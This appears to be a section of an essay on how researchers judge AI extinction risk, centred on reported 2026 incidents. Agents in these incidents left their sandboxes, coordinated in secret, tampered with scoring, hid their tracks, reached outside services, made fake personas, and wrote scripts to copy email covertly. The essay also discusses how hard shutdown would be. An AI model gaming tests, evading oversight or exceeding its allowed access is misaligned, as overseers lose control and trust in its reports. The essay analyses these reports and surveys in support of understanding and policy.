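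Many machine learning researchers have similar instincts. One of Field's respondents complained that the passage they read contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization". Another objected to extending a trend line into the future, because trends stop. Field borrows an explanation from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, who distinguishes an engineering approach from a philosophical one. An engineer starts from faults that systems already have, or small ones likely to grow. A philosopher asks what a very advanced system would do, and accepts thought experiments about things no present system could do. Outside researchers who publish by improving on measured results will find the engineering approach natural, but much of the argument that AI could cause extinction uses the philosophical one.

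People with the same evidence may also report different things when asked for a probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, gives the example of a die on which you have seen one side with a star and two without, while the other three are hidden. If asked how confident you are that a star will come up, you might say one in six, because you know of only one star. If asked whether a star could come up, you might say four in six, because any of the hidden sides may have one too. Likewise, a sceptic who counts only demonstrated dangers will give a low figure, and a worried colleague who counts every danger nobody has ruled out will give a high one. CSET suggests stating both figures, which would show whether two people disagree about the world or only about how to report what they don't know.

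This explanation fits the failed debates better than ignorance does, since the participants understood each other's arguments but weighed them differently. It also predicts what might change a sceptic's mind. Rosenberg and colleagues had participants propose about 250 events that could happen by 2030 and estimate how each of the most promising would alter their forecasts. One of the most informative was a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would worry them more because they would have seen the danger demonstrated, while the concerned participants said they would worry less if years of progress passed without one.

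Yet they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This is partly because a consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If she now says 0.1%, she can't think there is more than a 10% chance that she will one day say 1%, because a tenth of 1% is already 0.1%. So even a sceptic who is willing to learn from events will, almost by definition, expect to remain sceptical.

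## How researchers reacted to the AI agent incidents of 2026

The sceptical forecasters in the 2023 debate had said they would worry more if METR or a similar group found that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents did something that partly resembled this, and METR was among the groups that investigated. The incident was a rare chance to see whether a real event would change views that months of discussion had barely changed.

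### What the agents did

The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* explains that OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by running hundreds of agents, programs that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human help. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Some tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The agents found a way to exchange messages, divided up the work and looked for other ways to satisfy the test. Some tried to interfere with the scoring or hide what they were doing. Many reached the internet and went on to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for information that would help them pass. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, puts the total at more than 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the hack.

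The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Hugging Face reported it on 16 July. OpenAI first noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible. Scientific American described the disclosed damage as limited.

Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AI tools had also carried out hacks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Britain's AI Security Institute then reported that agents in its security tests had created fake online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies.

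### Alarm inside the companies

The first large response came from employees of AI companies, who published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. It had more than 1,000 signatures at first and more than 1,300 by September. The Greek news site Insider lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It argued that society may need the option of buying time to deal with new risks, and that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone.

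The letter asked for the means to slow down, though some newspapers called it a demand for a slowdown. Its request was milder than the 2023 pause letter's call for a six-month halt. As with the earlier open letters, a signature did not show how likely the signer thought extinction was.

A few employees did say they were afraid. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, resigned on 8 September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". He claimed that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His job was to train new models, not to make them safe. Klainerman (2026) reports in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Coxon's posts received more than 170 million views within days.

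Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him the next day. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributes the estimate to Anthropic, but Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his post at length, and in it he calls the figure his personal view. He also wrote that the risk from present models is low, so he was not claiming that the July agents had come close to killing anyone. He fears superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors with little human help.

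Hubinger's figure seems less extraordinary next to the AI authors' median of 10%, but their estimates also covered permanent disempowerment and mostly had no deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave only a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050, even with rapid progress. Hubinger is far more worried than those experts, but not unusual among safety-focused researchers.

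Others in that group were just as alarmed. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

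Most of these people had held such views for years, but Amodei changed his mind about policy, which makes his reaction more informative. In an essay of 12 September, he wrote that slowing down had made little sense to him in 2023, when models could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious cyberattacks. He now called the situation "totally different" because current systems provide much more evidence of what AI can do and how it fails. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him.

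Coxon says his colleagues keep building something they fear because they expect nobody else to act responsibly. Anthropic made a similar argument in February, when it dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. It said less careful rivals would dominate if it paused alone. According to *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, a Turkish news report by Yeni Akit, the researcher Geoffrey Irving rejects this argument and says the companies present the matter as a coordination problem when each of them could simply stop.

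### Outside researchers who saw a warning

Yoshua Bengio called the hack "deeply concerning" in July. *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach 'deeply concerning'*, in the Indian Express, quotes him as saying that controlled tests had shown agents cheating and deceiving for months, and that a real case should now be a wake-up call. In September, after Hubinger's post, Geoffrey Hinton said that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate. In November Stuart Russell, who is harder to class as an outsider, told a conference in India that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. He said the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, and that the next such event could hit the financial markets.

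These three had been giving the same warning since at least 2023, so their reactions do not show that the incidents changed anyone's mind. However, their reactions are evidence against Michael I. Jordan's claim, made in the same month as Hinton's remark, that only young people at AI companies seriously fear an existential threat.

James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist who works on security, told the Harvard Gazette (*When AI goes rogue*, 2026) that two such incidents within weeks were "quite concerning". In 2025, his research group had published a paper on hardware and software that would make it harder for a model to escape from a sandbox, and some people had told the group that it was guarding against science fiction. His examples of possible harm were a model breaking into the power grid or manipulating the stock market, and he did not predict extinction.

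Joshua Joseph, the chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, went further, telling Harvard Magazine in *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* that AI agents may not remain under humanity's collective control. To switch off a dangerous agent, as people often suggest, Joseph says someone would have to trace the harm to the agent, find the hardware it is running on and have the power to shut that hardware down. Knowing how to shut it down may be of little use if the agent runs in a country that refuses to help or on many machines at once.

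In late September two outside researchers, Hinton and Bengio, published a joint paper on an intelligence explosion with others including two laboratory staff members, Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In the paper, they urge politicians to oversee models that improve themselves, according to Yeni Akit.

The AAAI panel of 2009 had been sceptical of an intelligence explosion. By 2026 the idea had become respectable enough for two Turing Award winners and senior figures at the two leading companies to ask for laws about it in a joint paper. But co-authors choose each other, so the paper is no better evidence of what the average computer scientist thinks than the open letters are.

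### Leaky sandboxes or loss of control

Yann LeCun thought the incidents showed only bad engineering. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI's sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He thought better design and supervision would have prevented all of the incidents.

Other outside researchers also blamed the companies but still saw reason to worry. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, replied to Bengio that calling an agent reckless is a category error, because a program has no purposes beyond the specifications, incentives and tests its developers chose. She considers deception in a test to be evidence of an inadequate safety case. She thinks the language matters because people who say that the model "wanted" something tend to call for alignment research, while people who blame the company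 ask for compulsory testing, incident reports and liability.

Gary Marcus took a similar view in July. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he took small comfort that the system had not set itself a goal and was only trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that protect its public products, so the test showed roughly the worst that could happen. But he expected future models to get past those filters too, and concluded that the hack should be a wake-up call and that developers should slow down or pause.

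In late August Marcus and the neuroscientist Anil Seth criticised a popular account of the incident by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had described the agents as secret civilisations and, according to Olson, wrote of a "conspiracy" in which some of them "sacrificed" themselves. In *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) quotes Seth as calling this dangerously misleading. Seth still thought the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that companies needed far better evaluations and sandboxes. After its own investigation, OpenAI gave a plainer explanation than Patel's, attributing the agents' behaviour to reward hacking and extreme persistence on hard tasks.

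The best evidence that managers were to blame came out on 29 September. The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the hack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) called for OpenAI to replace its management and wrote that the company's "so-called rogue agents" only do what people program them to do.

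That last claim is true in one sense, but it doesn't answer the people who fear loss of control. OpenAI set the agents a task, but nobody told them to build a message network, tamper with the scoring or cover their tracks. A hole in the sandbox explains how they got out but not why they looked for one. The machines in Wiener's and Russell's examples also did harm without any goal of their own, so the lack of such a goal, which reassured Marcus a little, is what people who fear loss of control would expect. It does count against the more dramatic idea that the agents had formed lasting ambitions, and there is no good evidence for that idea.

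The hacks are also harder to blame on one company's carelessness because they happened at several companies, although companies racing each other may all skip the same precautions. Anthropic blamed its own incidents on human error involving an evaluation partner. Mickens found both companies' explanations plausible but noted that outsiders could not fully check them.

A later case differs because the agent never left its sandbox. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, after a reset of its context (the text it was working from), had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing e-mail to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. If so, a safety measure caused a fault that its designers had not foreseen, which is the kind of problem alignment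 researchers study. A security expert could fairly reply that good access controls would have stopped the scripts anyway.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in September that both sides were partly right. Their essay in AI as Normal Technology, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, said that OpenAI had neglected precautions and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face hack. But it denied that securing AI agents is just a matter of applying thirty-year-old security methods. They think control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments pay for research, turn its results into usable tools and make sure that developers adopt them. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and suggested standards for how AI companies run themselves as a way to "pace the frontier". They described themselves as cautiously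 optimistic and explained how the new evidence had changed their views on safety.

This is a notable shift by two of the best-known sceptics, but a smaller one than the phrase "pace the frontier" suggests. They had always said that safety depends on how people control a system, so an incident caused by poor controls fits their theory. Their emphasis on how much work control will need as agents improve is new.

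According to Narayanan and Kapoor, cybersecurity specialists mostly saw the hack as the result of skipping basic precautions. But Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that although OpenAI's test was "totally normal", models had become powerful enough for a failed test to harm real systems. He expects people to look back on the incident as an "inflection point in AI safety".

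Each side also saw the hack as proof of what it already believed. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the EA community, says that once-theoretical arguments are "now being borne out by reality". LeCun saw proof that the companies were incompetent. The next few years could show which side is right. If the companies build competent sandboxes and the incidents stop while models keep improving, LeCun will have been right that this was an engineering problem. If agents keep getting past good controls, the people who fear loss of control will have a much stronger case. The disclosures since July do not settle the question, because in September OpenAI announced a new system for reporting incidents, which would probably have led it to report more of them even if its agents had behaved no worse.

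The disagreement affected policy less than might be expected from its tone. Dignum, Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor all want outsiders to be able to hold AI companies accountable, and Bengio can agree to that without giving up his fears. LeCun differs from them because he objects more to how the companies' leaders talk about AI than to how the companies build it.

### Doubts about the step from hacking to extinction

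A few critics argued that even a real loss of control in July would be little evidence that AI could cause human extinction. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, believes that something like AGI may already exist. Yet in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he told Mounk that extinction by AI is comparable to the possibility that aliens will land tomorrow, and called it a "made-up risk" that people take from films. He considers nuclear and biological war real risks because we understand how they would happen. But Turing and Wiener reached the idea of extinction by AI by thinking about how machines follow instructions, though films may explain why the public finds it easy to picture.

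The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who is not an AI researcher, disputes the mechanism that Hubinger fears, in which AI improves itself at an increasing pace. He concedes that AI systems have improved parts of their own learning process. AlphaZero, for example, taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. But people designed the framework each time, and Klainerman sees nothing close to a process that sustains and speeds itself up. He compares the pursuit of such a process with attempts to create life in the laboratory, where after seventy years chemists can make many of the components but cannot get them to work together as a living cell. He also asks what score a machine could have maximised to discover calculus or the theory of evolution.

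His argument is a good reason to doubt that a self-sustaining explosion is near. It is weaker evidence that AI is safe, because a machine might not need to invent a new science to become dangerous. Pachocki wrote in September that AI doesn't have to match every human ability to be very useful or very dangerous, and "just needs to surpass enough of them". The July agents found a way into a company's servers without any new theory of computing. Extinction would take far more than that, and neither Pachocki nor Klainerman can say how much.

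### A poll of 103 researchers

Nearly everyone quoted so far chose to speak in public. The online publication Cybernews tried to find out what other researchers thought by running an online poll between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, says that 103 people took part, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints.

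| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of the most advanced AI | Slow it down | 39.2% |
| | Suspend it temporarily | 15.7% |
| | Keep the present pace | 25.5% |
| Could self-improving AI be a major risk to humanity within five years? | Very plausible | 30.4% |
| | Somewhat plausible | 33.3% |
| | Not at all plausible | 7.8% |
| When will AI be able to improve itself? | It already can | 26.2% |
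| | Within two years | 21.4% |
| | In 3 to 25 years | 35.0% |
| | Never | 2.9% |
| Greatest risk of the next ten years | Misuse by people | 37.9% |
| | Effects on society, such as concentrated power | 28.2% |
| | Misaligned AI | 20.4% |
| Long-run effect on humanity | Very or fairly good | 48.5% |
| | Somewhat negative | 19.4% |
| | Extremely negative | 9.7% |

The first two rows add up to 55%, or about 56 people, which is probably the majority for slowing or stopping that Sandle reported in November. Even if Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random from all AI researchers, the margin of error would be nearly ten percentage points either way. The true share could be anywhere from 45% to 65%, so the poll couldn't establish that a majority of researchers wants a slowdown.

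Recruitment is a bigger problem. Playtech's report doesn't give the number of invitations or the response rate for Cybernews, so readers can't judge how much non-response bias there might be. The poll also ran within a month of Coxon's resignation, when researchers with strong feelings about extinction risk, on either side, had more reason than usual to answer. Only 21% of the respondents were from North America, where the companies at the centre of the dispute are based.

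The survey's wording also makes the results hard to interpret. A quarter of respondents said that AI can already improve itself, slightly more than the 22% who said that AGI already exists. Some of that quarter may have been thinking of assistants that help engineers write code for the next model, rather than the process that Hubinger fears. The word "plausible" also doesn't specify a probability, as in the 2022 survey of language researchers.

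The priorities in the Cybernews survey resemble those in the much larger University College London survey of 2024, in which researchers also worried more about what people do with AI than about AI that escapes control. Misalignment got 20% in the Cybernews survey, compared with at most 12% in the London survey for all the answers that might refer to advanced AI out of control. Concern about misalignment seems to have grown, but the question format could easily account for the difference, since Cybernews offered a short list of options and the London team let people write whatever they liked.

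Researchers may not be more cautious than other people. A Politico poll in mid-September found that 45% to 51% of the public in six Western countries wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. Only 16% of the Cybernews respondents chose a pause, though they could also choose a slowdown.

No larger survey of AI authors conducted since the July hack has come to light. The latest AI Impacts answers date from December 2024, before the incidents, so apparently nobody has measured whether opinion in the field has changed. If the share of AI authors who put the risk at 10% or more had risen by five percentage points since 2024, a new survey would need about 1,600 respondents, roughly as many as AI Impacts had that year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A survey of 103 respondents, even randomly chosen ones, would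 have the same chance only if the share had risen by about 14 points.
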